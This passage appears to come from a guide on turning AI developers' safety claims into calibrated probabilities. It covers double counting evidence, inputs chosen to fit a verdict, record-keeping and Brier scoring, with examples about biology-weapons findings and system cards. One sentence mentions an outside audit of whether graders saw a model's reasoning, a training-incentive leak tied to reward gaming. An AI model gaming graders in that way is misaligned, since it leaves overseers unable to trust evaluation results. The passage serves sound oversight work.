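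The reader can catch this by asking which inputs would change if the fact turned out to be wrong. If Anthropic had used 30 chemists, the reader would want to reverse all three changes, so they should count as one. A single event can justify two changes if each has its own evidence. A developer that shortened its tests to meet a launch date may also have explained away a borderline result, but the reader needs evidence of that besides the launch date.

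Double counting can also favor a developer. Anthropic made the same "not CB-2" finding for Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and based the Opus 5 finding on a comparison with Mythos 5. A reader who treated the four findings as independent would reach 97% instead of 89%.

### Choosing inputs to fit a verdict

Someone who already distrusts Anthropic could choose a prior of 70%, a miss rate of 70% and a misreporting rate of 60%, and report 72% confidence in the weapons claim. An admirer could choose 95%, 30% and 10%, and report 98%. Each of these inputs is defensible, so the bias is hard to see in any single number.

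Bias is easier to see when the inputs are considered together. Both people took every input from the end of the range that suited them. Three inputs chosen at random would all lean the same way one time in four, so this is a warning sign, not proof. A better test is to imagine that a rival company made the same claim. A reader who gives Anthropic's biology tests a miss rate of 50% should give OpenAI the same rate for similar tests, or be able to point to a relevant difference.

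It also helps to write down the inputs before multiplying them, and to keep the old figure whenever one changes. A dated list makes it easier to tell whether a change was justified by new evidence or made because someone disliked the answer. Two readers who disagree can each set the range for the input they care about least, then argue only about the input that most affects the result.

### Recording estimates and scoring them

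Each claim's entry should contain the developer's exact words, the document and its date, every input with a one-line reason, the result with its range, and the event that would settle whether the claim is true. The reader should keep a copy of the document, because developers revise these documents. OpenAI was still adding to Astra's system card on September 29, almost four weeks after the release.

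Few safety claims are ever clearly confirmed or refuted, so it helps to add a narrower question that will have a clear answer. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives after its four months at OpenAI. A reader who thinks there is a 49% chance that graders saw the newest model's reasoning, and that Apollo would find and publish 30% of such leaks, should record a 15% chance that the report will reveal one.

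The Brier score is a simple way to grade the estimates. The reader writes the probability as a decimal, subtracts 1 if the claim proved true or 0 if it proved false, and squares the answer. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The 89% estimate for the weapons claim would score 0.01 if the claim proved true and 0.79 if it proved false.

Besides the final estimate, the reader should score the prior and the estimate they would have reached by trusting the developer as they would a competent speaker with no stake, at a ratio of 19. For the weapons claim, these are 85% and 99%. If the priors have the best average score over 20 or 30 settled claims, the developers' statements misled the reader even after the discount, and the ratios should come down. If the estimates at a ratio of 19 have the best average, the discount was too heavy.

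Shorter lists give little evidence, because even a reader whose 90% estimates are exactly right will see two or more failures in ten such claims about a quarter of the time.

Safety claims are easier to refute than to confirm, so the first claims to be resolved will mostly be false, and a reader who scored only those would end up trusting no developer. It is fairer to set an end date when recording each claim and to score the claim as true if outsiders have had a real chance to refute it by then and have not. If outsiders have had no such chance, as with most claims about models that only the developer's staff use, the reader should leave the claim unscored and keep a count of such claims.
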